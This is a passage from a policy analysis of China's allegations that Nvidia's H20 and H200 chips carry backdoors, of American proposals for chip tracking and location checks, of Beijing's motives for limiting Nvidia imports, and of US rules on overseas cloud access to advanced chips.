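In the first method, a manufacturer could add a circuit to the chip's power management unit that, on a remote command, cuts power to the processor's core or pushes the voltage to an unstable level. Yuyuan Tantian also described a version that needs no network connection and shuts the chip down after 500 hours of use. The second method changes the chip's startup program so that it checks a condition, such as the chip's location or a valid licence. If the check fails, the program prevents the chip from starting or makes it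 run more slowly. Yuyuan Tantian added that almost all H20s go to China, so a shutdown aimed at that model would harm hardly anyone else.

These designs are plausible, and the start-up check closely resembles the licensing schemes that American researchers have proposed. But they show only that a backdoor is possible. Neither article reports that anyone tried to find the extra circuit in a real H20 or to detect the chip responding to a hidden command, and it would take one of these to show that a backdoor exists.

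Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company Qihoo 360, focused on where a backdoor could be hidden. Some chipmakers have added a small second processor that supervises the main one and has its own miniature operating system and means of communication. Makers say this helps administrators manage their machines. Zhou worries that an accidental or deliberate flaw in its software would let an outsider operate undetected. Because such processors exist, his concern is not purely theoretical, but he gave no example of improper activity by one in the H20.

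Zhou considered software an easier route. The driver, the program through which a computer operates a graphics chip, is large and complex, and nobody can easily check every update in full. A malicious update could record how long a device runs and work out its location from nearby Wi-Fi networks. The Wi-Fi example suits an office computer better than a data-centre server, which normally uses cables, but the argument about updates is stronger. Yuyuan Tantian applied it to CUDA, the Nvidia software platform on which more than four million developers rely. Customers who want CUDA's latest features must install new software, so a backdoor could be added years after a clean chip passed tests on delivery. Monitoring outgoing network traffic, as the Ministry of State Security recommended, might reveal a chip that reports its position, but not a timer that sends no data.

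Both articles also cite history, but the evidence is more mixed than they suggest. Their main example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted in 1993 for AT&T's encrypted telephones. The government would have been able to obtain the keys and listen to calls. Researchers found serious flaws, and the project collapsed within about three years. Clipper shows that an American government once wanted built-in access to a commercial product. But the government announced the plan publicly, and the purpose was to listen to calls, not to disable machines. Yuyuan Tantian claimed, without offering evidence, that the failure taught Washington to install backdoors secretly.

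The other example is Intel's Management Engine, a separate controller that Intel has built into nearly all its processors since 2008. In 2017 researchers at a Russian security company found a hidden setting in its firmware that switches the controller off. Qi'anxin repeated an allegation that the NSA had asked Intel for this "backdoor switch". "Backdoor" is an odd name for the setting, because it turns off the component that critics of the Management Engine distrust. An agency that asked for it would more likely have been protecting its own computers. Still, the episode shows that a mass-produced chip can contain an undocumented function, which supports the claim that a buyer can't rule one out.

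A better precedent for Chinese suspicions appeared during the campaign, when Reuters reported on 13 August that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they suspected smugglers would divert. DW (2025) covered the report in Chinese. The servers came from makers such as Dell and Super Micro and contained Nvidia or AMD chips. In one case from 2024, investigators had hidden small trackers in the packaging and even inside the servers. These were separate devices in selected shipments, and nothing in the report suggests that the chips themselves were used for tracking. The report makes Chinese suspicion of American intentions more reasonable, but it adds nothing to the case against the H20.

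Zhou raised the possibility that an intelligence agency might plant a backdoor without the manufacturer's knowledge, in which case Nvidia's denial could be honest but wrong. Zhou claimed that American agents had once broken into a US hard-disk company and put malicious code in the firmware of new drives, but *Global Times* named neither the agency nor the company.

Liu Xinran, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, made the most careful of the Chinese arguments. Nvidia keeps most of the H20's design secret and does not publish the code of its key drivers and firmware, so outsiders have to reverse-engineer the finished product. Liu thought they could not do that effectively in a short time. Liu was explaining why a buyer cannot quickly confirm Nvidia's denial, not showing that the denial is false.

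Independent research supports Liu. *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (Schneier, 2018) highlighted a technique for making malicious changes during manufacture that are extremely hard to see, though the technique's inventors knew of no reported case of hardware sabotage in practice. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the available countermeasures and concluded that none gives enough protection on its own.

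Washington used the same reasoning against Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker. Schneier's *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* describes the American worry that Beijing could order Huawei to put backdoors in the equipment it sells abroad, and that customers have no way to verify that it hasn't. An American who accepted that as a reason to keep Huawei out of a telephone network can't easily dismiss Liu's argument about a Chinese data centre.

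### The American report behind Yuyuan Tantian's article

Yuyuan Tantian drew on Chinese specialists, but its main evidence was an American policy paper, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The article used the paper to list what "on-chip governance" could do: withhold a licence so that a chip stops working, locate a chip by timing its replies to several servers, record how someone uses it, and prevent its use in large clusters or with unapproved code. It also repeated the paper's finding that chips from Nvidia and other leading firms already have many of the required features.

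Much of this is accurate. CNAS did recommend that every high-performance data-centre chip have a security module that would block it if its software or operating licence were out of date. It suggested that firmware updates could bring an early version of such licences to exported chips. It also noted that once the features were mandatory in the most powerful chips, they would not need to be used immediately, because they would allow a rapid response later. A Chinese buyer would find that passage more troubling than anything about ping times, since it describes a control that could sit unused in a chip until Washington chose to activate it.

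Yuyuan Tantian's article omitted CNAS's statement that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure "back doors", and its call for checks that a chip's user knows about and that keep the user's data private. It left out CNAS's assessment that existing chips had only some of the necessary parts and that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the system secure enough. The article also didn't mention that CNAS considered international agreements on AI a later use for the same mechanisms, so a large Chinese audience saw the idea presented only as a means of American control.

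Yuyuan Tantian also presented recommendations from CNAS, a think tank, as a system that "the U.S." had designed. CNAS had proposed giving chipmakers that built in the mechanisms easier access to export markets, including lower-risk customers in China. By pairing this proposal with Washington's recent decision to allow the H20 back into China, the article insinuated that Nvidia had provided a backdoor in exchange for permission. But according to Chen, Nvidia was already selling the H20 in China in late 2023, before CNAS published its proposal. A later software update could in theory have added a backdoor, but the article identifies no such update.

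The article's account of the Chip Security Act has a similar flaw. It said Foster's bill would make chipmakers install "backdoors", meaning both tracking and remote shutdown. Foster did want both, but the bill as introduced required location verification, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). *Global Times* was more precise, attributing the tracking requirement to the bill and the idea of blocking start-up to Foster personally.

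### Is a disclosed location check a backdoor?

In a blog post on 5 August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's David Reber Jr. argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch. He noted that Nvidia's chips also run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so the damage could spread well beyond AI. He cited the Clipper chip as proof that official backdoors fail, within days of Chinese media citing it as proof that Washington installs them. He rejected the comparison with the "find my phone" feature because phone owners choose and control it, whereas a hardware switch would be permanent.

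Supporters of chip tracking can accept nearly all of that, since Reber objects to secret access and remote disablement, and a timed location check needs neither. The owner can know about the check, and it shows roughly where the chip is without giving the server on the other end access to the data or control of the chip. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the check would give only a general, country-level location. A disclosed check of this kind is not a "backdoor" in the usual sense of a hidden way in that the owner has not agreed to.

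This is a good answer to the wording of the complaint but only partly addresses its substance. The Washington consultant Joseph Hoefer told Asia Times that any system that collects chip locations is itself a target for attackers. More importantly, Foster's May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, already paired location checks with chip licences that expire. Disclosure does little for a Chinese company in that case, because knowing exactly how its chips could stop working would not keep them running.

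Nvidia's distinction between hardware controls and optional software has also weakened, now that the company is making its monitoring software compulsory for some foreign customers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, treats the H20 dispute as an early example of the backlash that embedded security features can cause. American proposals and closed firmware were enough to start the dispute, even though nobody has shown that the H20 had such a feature.

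Closed firmware is also why Nvidia could not fully meet the demand for "convincing security proofs". A customer can test a disclosed location check, but must trust Nvidia that the chip has no undisclosed functions. Nvidia could let outside engineers inspect its code and designs. This would make a hidden function less likely, but no inspection using the methods that Ilhan and colleagues reviewed could prove that there is none.

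## Is the complaint about security, industrial policy or bargaining?

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia since August 2025 looks more like industrial policy than fear of backdoors. Officials turned American chips away when they thought Chinese ones were good enough, and let some in when Chinese companies ran short of computing power. Reports of those decisions describe quotas and shortages, not inspections. Security and trade diplomacy also influenced the decisions, but addressing the security complaint alone may change very little.

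### What each motive predicts

| Motive | Which chips should face pressure | When pressure should ease |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Any closed foreign chip, whether or not Washington wants to track it | Chinese engineers can inspect the design |
| Industrial policy | Foreign chips that Chinese chips could replace | Chinese supply falls short of demand |
| Bargaining | Chips that Washington wants to sell or has just restricted | Trade talks go well |

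Many events fit all three motives. Telling companies to avoid the H20, for example, would protect data, win customers for Huawei and annoy Washington. Cases where one motive would have led officials to act differently from the others are more useful.

### The guidance of 2025

Officials began steering companies away from Nvidia within two weeks of the CAC's summons over the H20. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that they had advised firms against using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work. The Financial Times reported in September that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia card for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese AI chips, which excluded AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia. All three reports relied on unnamed sources.

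A rule against every foreign chip fits the security explanation, but it also guarantees Chinese chipmakers a market. The September order reveals more about the motive. The Financial Times reported that regulators had asked Chinese chipmakers how their products compared with those Nvidia could legally sell in China, and had concluded that the Chinese chips were about as good. A regulator worried about backdoors would need to know how well the alternatives perform only to estimate how much harm a ban would do.

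American officials had also given Beijing an industrial reason to distrust the H20. According to Geopolitechs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly called it a "fourth-generation" chip that was not advanced, and said selling it could help curb Huawei's growth in China. Chinese commentators then became much more sceptical of the H20, and the commerce ministry flatly denied that Washington had lifted the ban at China's request.

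Market forecasts from that summer pointed the same way. According to *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of 'Kill Switches' in AI Chips* (Sun, 2025), the brokerage Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from 66% in 2024 to 54% in 2025, and China's self-sufficiency in AI chips to rise from 17% in 2024 to 55% by 2027. Bernstein made these forecasts before the official guidance could have had much effect. Even if they proved accurate, they would not show whether the growth in Chinese supply was a cause or a result of officials' tightening.

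### What happened when Washington allowed the H200

The H200 is a better test because Washington largely removed its own barrier and left the decision to Beijing. The H200 was the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Washington began reviewing export applications one by one in January 2026 and later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

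In May Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the company had not yet earned anything from the H200 in China and that it was uncertain whether Beijing would allow any imports. In mid-July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

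By then Beijing had started to relent. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) relays a report that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. Each company had to state how many it needed and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. By comparison, a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences granted case by case.

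The best clue to the motive is that companies had to explain why they needed the Nvidia chip instead of a Chinese one, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). An official who feared a backdoor would ask where the chip was going and what data it would handle. Analysts told Feng that Beijing probably wanted to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, also thought Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. If backdoors had been the main obstacle, access to the H200's design should have changed, but neither Feng nor The Straits Times mentions any new access.

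The timing also counts against both the security and bargaining explanations. Within a week of the reported easing, news came that the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures. Beijing still let the first deliveries go ahead, although fear of tracking should have made it stricter as a tracking law came closer, and a government using imports to bargain should have held them back in protest. However, the quantities were small, and a cautious buyer might want to stock up before tracking becomes compulsory.

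### The cost of holding chips back

On 6 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several major Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. By the end of October, according to the same report, carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. Officials were evidently willing to let China's AI companies pay much higher prices under a policy that favoured Chinese chips.

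The 600,000 figure may be too high, though Beijing was rationing the H200 either way. Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, which include the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 each, the price Burga's export-control proposal implies for an H100, that would pay for fewer than 100,000 chips. Either the two anonymous sources behind the 600,000 figure overstated it, or Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stock as sales to China.

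On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Without a stated reason, the halt is not evidence for any of the three explanations.

### What security and bargaining still explain

Security is still plausibly one reason for the policy. The Straits Times reports that Beijing worried that an influx of American H200 processors would hold back the Chinese chip industry and that the chips could pose a cybersecurity risk. Industrial policy explains the size of the quotas but does not by itself explain why officials were firmest about government and national-security work.

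Beijing reportedly wanted companies to keep their H200s for training models and to prefer Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models. This fits either an industrial policy motive or a security one. Chinese companies need the H200 most for training, so the rule reserves the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. It would also limit the damage from a remote shutdown, which would delay the next model without cutting off services that people already use.

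Another condition is harder to explain as protection against a kill switch. James reports that most of each company's allowance, which may be as large as 100,000 chips, must stay outside the mainland. This protects Chinese suppliers at home and keeps foreign hardware out of Chinese data centres. But if Washington could disable an H200, it could disable a Chinese company's chips in Malaysia as easily as chips in Shanghai.

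Chinese companies seem much less worried about backdoors than the CAC does. In October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The card is less powerful than the H200 and complies with US export rules. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. That would still be at least 150,000 cards.

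If Beijing admits those cards freely while holding back H200s, security will be a poor explanation, because both are closed products from the same American company. Industrial policy will also be a somewhat weaker explanation, since a Chinese chip can more easily replace a weak card than a strong one. Beijing applied that logic to the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025, and applying it to those cards would strengthen the industrial explanation.

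Bargaining is the hardest motive to test because almost any decision could be a tactic. For example, a negotiator who wants Blackwell chips might well refuse H200s first. But the CAC summoned Nvidia in July 2025 during a thaw in trade relations, when a simple bargaining theory would predict restraint. Washington then made a real concession on the H200, and Beijing left most of the chips uncollected for months. If Beijing had been hostile in order to win access to H200s, it should have taken more.

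Security measures can still become useful in negotiations. According to Geopolitechs, after Beijing barred Micron's products from critical infrastructure in 2023, the US commerce secretary and the Senate majority leader negotiated directly with the Chinese government. Officials who remember that episode can be sincerely concerned about security and also see that a complaint could give them leverage.

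### Too early to judge Nvidia's monitoring software

Chinese officials' reaction to Nvidia's monitoring software could become a better test of the security explanation once Nvidia makes the software compulsory for foreign cloud companies. If officials care mainly about who controls a chip, they should object far more to the compulsory version, whose results American auditors can use, than to an optional tool that owners can inspect and remove. If they mainly want to promote Chinese chips, they can cite either version as a reason to buy from Huawei.

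On 3 December, three days after Nvidia announced that requirement, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an appearance by Nvidia's Jensen Huang at a closed hearing in Congress. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that she did not know the details but that China's position on US chip export controls was "consistent", according to the state broadcaster CCTV. She did not mention the software, but the reporter had not asked about it.

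### What officials mean by "consistent"

Throughout November, the Foreign Ministry's standard answer to questions about chips was that China's position on American chip sales to China was consistent. Mao's colleague Guo Jiakun gave that answer in one sentence on 11 November, when Reuters asked about new calls in Congress for tighter limits, according to the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *美官员呼吁收紧对中国获取先进AI芯片的限制，外交部回应* (2026). Guo repeated it on 17 November when asked about a US investigation of a Singapore company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

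Mao said slightly more on 12 November, when a reporter asked whether Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought several H200s despite US controls. She said she was not aware of the case, called China's position consistent, and accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and suppressing Chinese institutions without justification. Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) reports the exchange.

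The formula leaves China's position unclear. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, gave a fuller version in July when journalists asked about the H200, saying that China favoured cooperation that benefits both countries and opposed "the politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of technology and trade. This is general enough for Beijing to attack Washington for withholding chips while itself withholding approval for chips that Washington has already licensed. The two are compatible if Beijing's objection is to Washington deciding which chips China can have.

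A week later Liu responded to the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill. In the remarks that Chow quotes, Liu rejected "negative content about China" in the legislation and told Washington to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". Most of the statement concerned damage to supply chains and the rules of free trade. Liu does not mention tracking, location checks or backdoors in the quoted remarks, although the Chip Security Act was one of the measures. This was an obvious occasion to raise tracking if it had been Beijing's main grievance.

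The sharpest criticism concerned a rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November, which requires licences for advanced chips sent to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Guo called such practices "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", and promised that China would take "necessary steps" to protect its interests. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports these remarks from 17 November, the day Guo dismissed the question about the Singapore company in one sentence.

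Beijing has obvious reasons to say little about smuggling. Admitting it would help those in Congress who want tracking, and condemning it would imply that Chinese buyers ought to obey American export rules. Beijing can object to a new restriction without running into either problem.

Trade diplomacy explains the tone of these answers better than it explains the import decisions. On 13 November, days before an Asia-Pacific summit, Bloomberg asked Mao whether American efforts to cut off Chinese companies' access to US computing power abroad violated the trade truce between the two countries. According to the technology news site TMTPost, Mao opposed the abuse of export controls and urged both sides to carry out what their leaders had agreed, but did not say that the truce had been broken. Four days later, after the Commerce Department had issued its rule, Guo did say that such practices went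 against the two sides' common understandings, an accusation that officials apparently held back until Washington had acted.

Taken together, the diplomats' statements of 2026 object to chip restrictions as a whole. The specific complaint about tracking came from the CAC, state media and security specialists in 2025. Diplomats usually speak in general terms, so their silence on tracking does not mean that the CAC has dropped its complaint. But it suggests that removing tracking from the defence bill would leave most of Beijing's stated objection in place.

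### Would a safer tracking design help?

The motives are hard to separate. *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, combines them. It lists American proposals for chip location technology alongside export controls as ways of suppressing China's chip sector. In a separate discussion of cybersecurity, it cites the reported H20 backdoor as an example of what can go wrong when China does not control its hardware. The CAC never published evidence of that backdoor, so the paper is using an unproven charge to support a broader policy.

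The paper's main remedy for both problems is Chinese chips. It recommends compulsory targets for the share of key components made in China. In finance, energy and defence, it favours processors based on RISC-V, an open standard for chip instructions, or on LoongArch, a Chinese one. It argues that this would prevent backdoors at the root. A security official and an industrial planner could support that programme for different reasons.

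The paper would still allow products from Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm that China cannot yet replace, subject to strict testing of each stage from design through manufacture to assembly. This is a recommendation from researchers, not government policy, but an American company could try to meet such a condition. Nvidia could open its firmware to Chinese testers and offer a chip with a location check that the owner can see and no means of remote shutdown. Officials who wanted to approve more H200s for training could then argue for it more easily.

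Better engineering would probably bring only a limited and temporary benefit. Once a Chinese chip can do the same work, industrial policy calls for excluding the Nvidia chip, however safe it is. Better engineering also can't resolve the diplomats' complaint, because even a perfectly transparent location check would help Washington keep its best chips out of China. Offering better chips in return for accepting the check may also achieve less than Americans expect, since Beijing took only a small share of the H200s it could have had.

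Offering to let Chinese engineers inspect the design would still be worthwhile, partly because of what the response would show. If Beijing approved many more chips after the inspection, and the shortage of Chinese chips had not worsened in the meantime, that would be the first strong evidence that security was the main obstacle. If approvals stayed the same, American designers would know that making the check safer was not enough.

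## How has Beijing answered US rules on cloud computing?

Beijing has treated US rules on cloud computing mainly as trade restrictions. In 2026 China's Commerce Ministry condemned two American steps against Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, complaining both times of harm to Chinese business and supply chains. The ministry's statements did not mention the customer information that Washington can obtain through such rules. A more detailed Chinese objection on that point came from Fudan University in Shanghai, in response to a draft that Washington never issued.

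### Why rented chips matter

Chinese companies may be able to rent chips that they are not allowed to buy. Washington licenses chips for China case by case only if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800 and qualifies, but its Blackwell chips score well above the limit. A company in Shanghai could still rent Blackwells in Malaysia, send its data there over the internet and download the finished model.

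For years, Chinese customers could legally use chips located abroad through the cloud. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power this way fell outside its rules, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The controls applied to the chips themselves, which never entered China.

Chinese companies also obtain chips abroad through subsidiaries. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites a single anonymous industry source's guess that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies this way. Chinese officials also reportedly told companies to keep most of their H200 allowance outside the mainland, so an American rule against Chinese computing abroad affects companies that are using chips overseas at Beijing's direction.

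### From identity checks to licences

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, to identify every foreign customer by collecting names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks, and estimate the computation used. The proposal was not meant to stop foreigners from renting chips in general. The department had not finalized it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement. The identity checks rested on an older order, so the revocation did not by itself end that part of the proposal.

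The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was much broader. It revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights (the learned numbers) of certain closed AI models. It would have put the whole world under a tiered licensing system, in which data-centre operators seeking special authorisation would have had to show where their chips were. China's Commerce Ministry responded the same day, saying that Washington was extending its "long-arm jurisdiction" and obstructing other countries' normal trade with China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

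When the administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, it created a new gap. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, even for use elsewhere. The diffusion rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, so companies could wonder whether the requirement still applied. Tom's Hardware cites a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia as an example of the overseas buyers involved.

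On 31 May 2026 BIS announced that the requirement had applied all along. Exporters therefore have to find out who ultimately owns a buyer. However, the guidance let data centres that already held unlicensed chips keep using them until further notice. Asked about the guidance four days later, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yongqian accused Washington of repeatedly abusing export controls and urged it to stop "discriminatory measures against China" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). The reply did not mention subsidiaries, cloud computing or ownership checks.

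Congress, meanwhile, was working on the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled chips. IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that existing controls do not clearly cover rented computing power, and that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. Senator McCormick's office (2025) gives the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. If the bill passed, what information providers had to collect would depend largely on Commerce's rules.

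The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Chinese business news outlet Caixin, in *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026), said the bill was meant to prevent Chinese entities from getting around export controls, much as an American sponsor might describe it. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields.

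### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November, without waiting for Congress, BIS released a rule on supplying advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world. Suppliers need a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is less than a hundredth of the number of chips that frontier developers typically use to train a model.

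The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among connected sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers changes of use. A Malaysian operator who bought chips for local customers would need a licence before giving Chinese customers access above the threshold. Operators already providing such access have from 19 November 2026 until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

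The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. It also has a separate licence requirement for chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries, but companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, don't need the data-centre licence, but this exemption also carries reporting duties, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

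BIS openly states the purpose of the restrictions in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), writing that they will "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. It gives military and intelligence uses as the reason.

The Commerce Ministry replied the next day. In its Chinese text, carried by the news site of the *Yangtse Evening Post*, the ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It said the measure departed from what the two presidents had agreed and destabilised the global chip supply chain. It also threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, which it had not done in its June reply. The complaint was sharper and more specific than the one in June, but it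 still did not mention customers' data.

### Three separate objections

Beijing's simplest objection is to the loss of access. Chinese companies want computing power, and Washington is restricting another way to get it. Better privacy safeguards would not address this objection, because protecting the information Washington holds about a company does not restore the company's access to servers.

Beijing also objects to the reach of American law into third countries. In November a Foreign Ministry spokesperson repeated the charge of "long-arm jurisdiction". The charge has substance, because under the rule a company in Kuala Lumpur may need Washington's permission to serve a customer from Shanghai, although neither company is American. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing under US export rules. Washington answers that the chips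 rely on American technology and that its existing controls apply to them abroad. But BIS had previously told the industry that providing cloud computing was not an export, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the new rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. A foreign operator could reasonably complain that the terms changed after it bought the chips.

Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) focuses much more on disclosure. It examines a draft BIS rule that Bloomberg revealed on 5 March 2026 and the US government withdrew about a week later. As Fudan reconstructs the rule from press reports, purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the lightest controls. Larger projects would have needed prior approval, and those above 200,000 chips would also have needed security assurances from the host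 government and investment in American AI.

To get approval, a data-centre operator would have had to tell Washington what the centre was for, who was renting its computing power and what kind of model they were building. Fudan calls this a "largely one-way transparency requirement". Operators who refused to identify their customers would probably get no chips, but identifying them might lose the customers' trust. American officials might also have entered data centres abroad to inspect servers and read operating logs. Fudan treats this as a threat to the host country's sovereignty and compares the result to an American "enclave" on foreign soil.

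Fudan pieced together much of this from leaks and existing American practice, and it often says only what Washington "may" require. The November rule's published summary calls for checks on ownership but does not mention handing over a model's design. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official whom Fudan quotes, also worried about overreach. He called the draft's licence requirements "overly broad" and feared that Washington would use them as leverage over allies.

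The word "one-way" matters for verification because a person who objects to one-way disclosure might accept disclosure if Americans had to disclose the same things, whereas someone who thinks cloud customers' identities should never leave the data centre would not. Fudan's article leaves that possibility open but doesn't propose a reciprocal system. It says little about protecting Chinese customers in particular and focuses mainly on countries in Europe and Southeast Asia that want computing power without American supervision.

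The ministry's silence on customer data is harder to interpret. Its replies are only a few sentences long, and a trade ministry can be expected to focus on trade. The CAC, which regulates data security, would be more likely to complain about data. Still, when the ministry had a chance to object to the ownership checks in November, it defended trade with third countries instead.

### A Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia

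Suppose a Shanghai company rents 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian operator for 60 days to train a language model. The chips add up to about 32 million TPP, well above the November threshold. Each might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or some 40% of its peak speed. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the whole run takes:

2,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations

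Under the 2024 proposal, an American cloud company renting out those chips would have had to identify the customer and might have had to report the training run, while a Malaysian company renting out its own machines would not have had to report anything. The November rule also covers the Malaysian company, because supplying or using its chips for this customer now requires a licence. To judge an application properly, BIS would need to know who the customer is, who owns it and how much computing power it wants.

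A full reporting rule would give Washington the facts below. The last column assumes an agreement in which both countries limit the size of training runs:

| Fact reported | Use in denying service | Use in a mutual limit |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's parent company is in Shanghai | Shows that the job needs a licence | Shows which government must answer for the run |
| It is renting 2,000 H100s | Shows that the job is over the threshold | Lets inspectors check the declared size of the run |
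| The run will last 60 days and take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations | Helps officials judge how capable the model could be | Shows whether the run is within the limit |
| The chips are in a named Malaysian data centre | Identifies the operator to warn or penalise | Tells inspectors which site to visit |

The two uses could lead to opposite decisions about the same data centre. One possible limit is 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting large models in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order. The Shanghai company's run would be about a twenty-fifth of that size, so the limit would allow it, but BIS could refuse it a licence today. An American company training a model with 10²⁷ operations in the same data centre would use ten times the limit, but the November rule's control on Chinese customers would not apply to it.

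As with location checks, a mutual limit would have to cover the American side too, and reports on American training runs would have to go to Beijing or to a body both governments trusted. Malaysia would have to agree to the reporting and to any inspections on its territory, and its consent would largely answer the objection about long-arm jurisdiction.

The two uses also require different information. Washington must know who owns a customer to deny service to Chinese companies, while an inspector enforcing a limit on each training run mainly needs to know how large the run is. Identity would still matter if a company split one job among several operators, but the inspector could catch that if the company had the same code number with every operator. Someone trusted by both sides would have to check who was behind each number, but the company's name would not have to reach the other government.

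## Does China object to overseeing compute, or to who oversees it?

Chinese writing on compute governance is mostly about who owns processing power and who can cut it off. Little of it covers inspecting compute, so Beijing's own practice is better evidence. Chinese authorities collect a good deal of information about data centres at home and have claimed the right to trace Chinese rare earths through factories abroad, so they plainly don't reject oversight as a method. It is much less clear that they would accept oversight by anyone else, even a neutral body.

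### What *suanli zhili* means

In English, "compute governance" usually means using compute to govern AI. Chinese writers more often use *suanli zhili* (*suanli* is computing power, *zhili* is governance) to mean governing compute itself, much as a government might manage electricity, by building enough of it, connecting it, setting standards for it and sharing it out.

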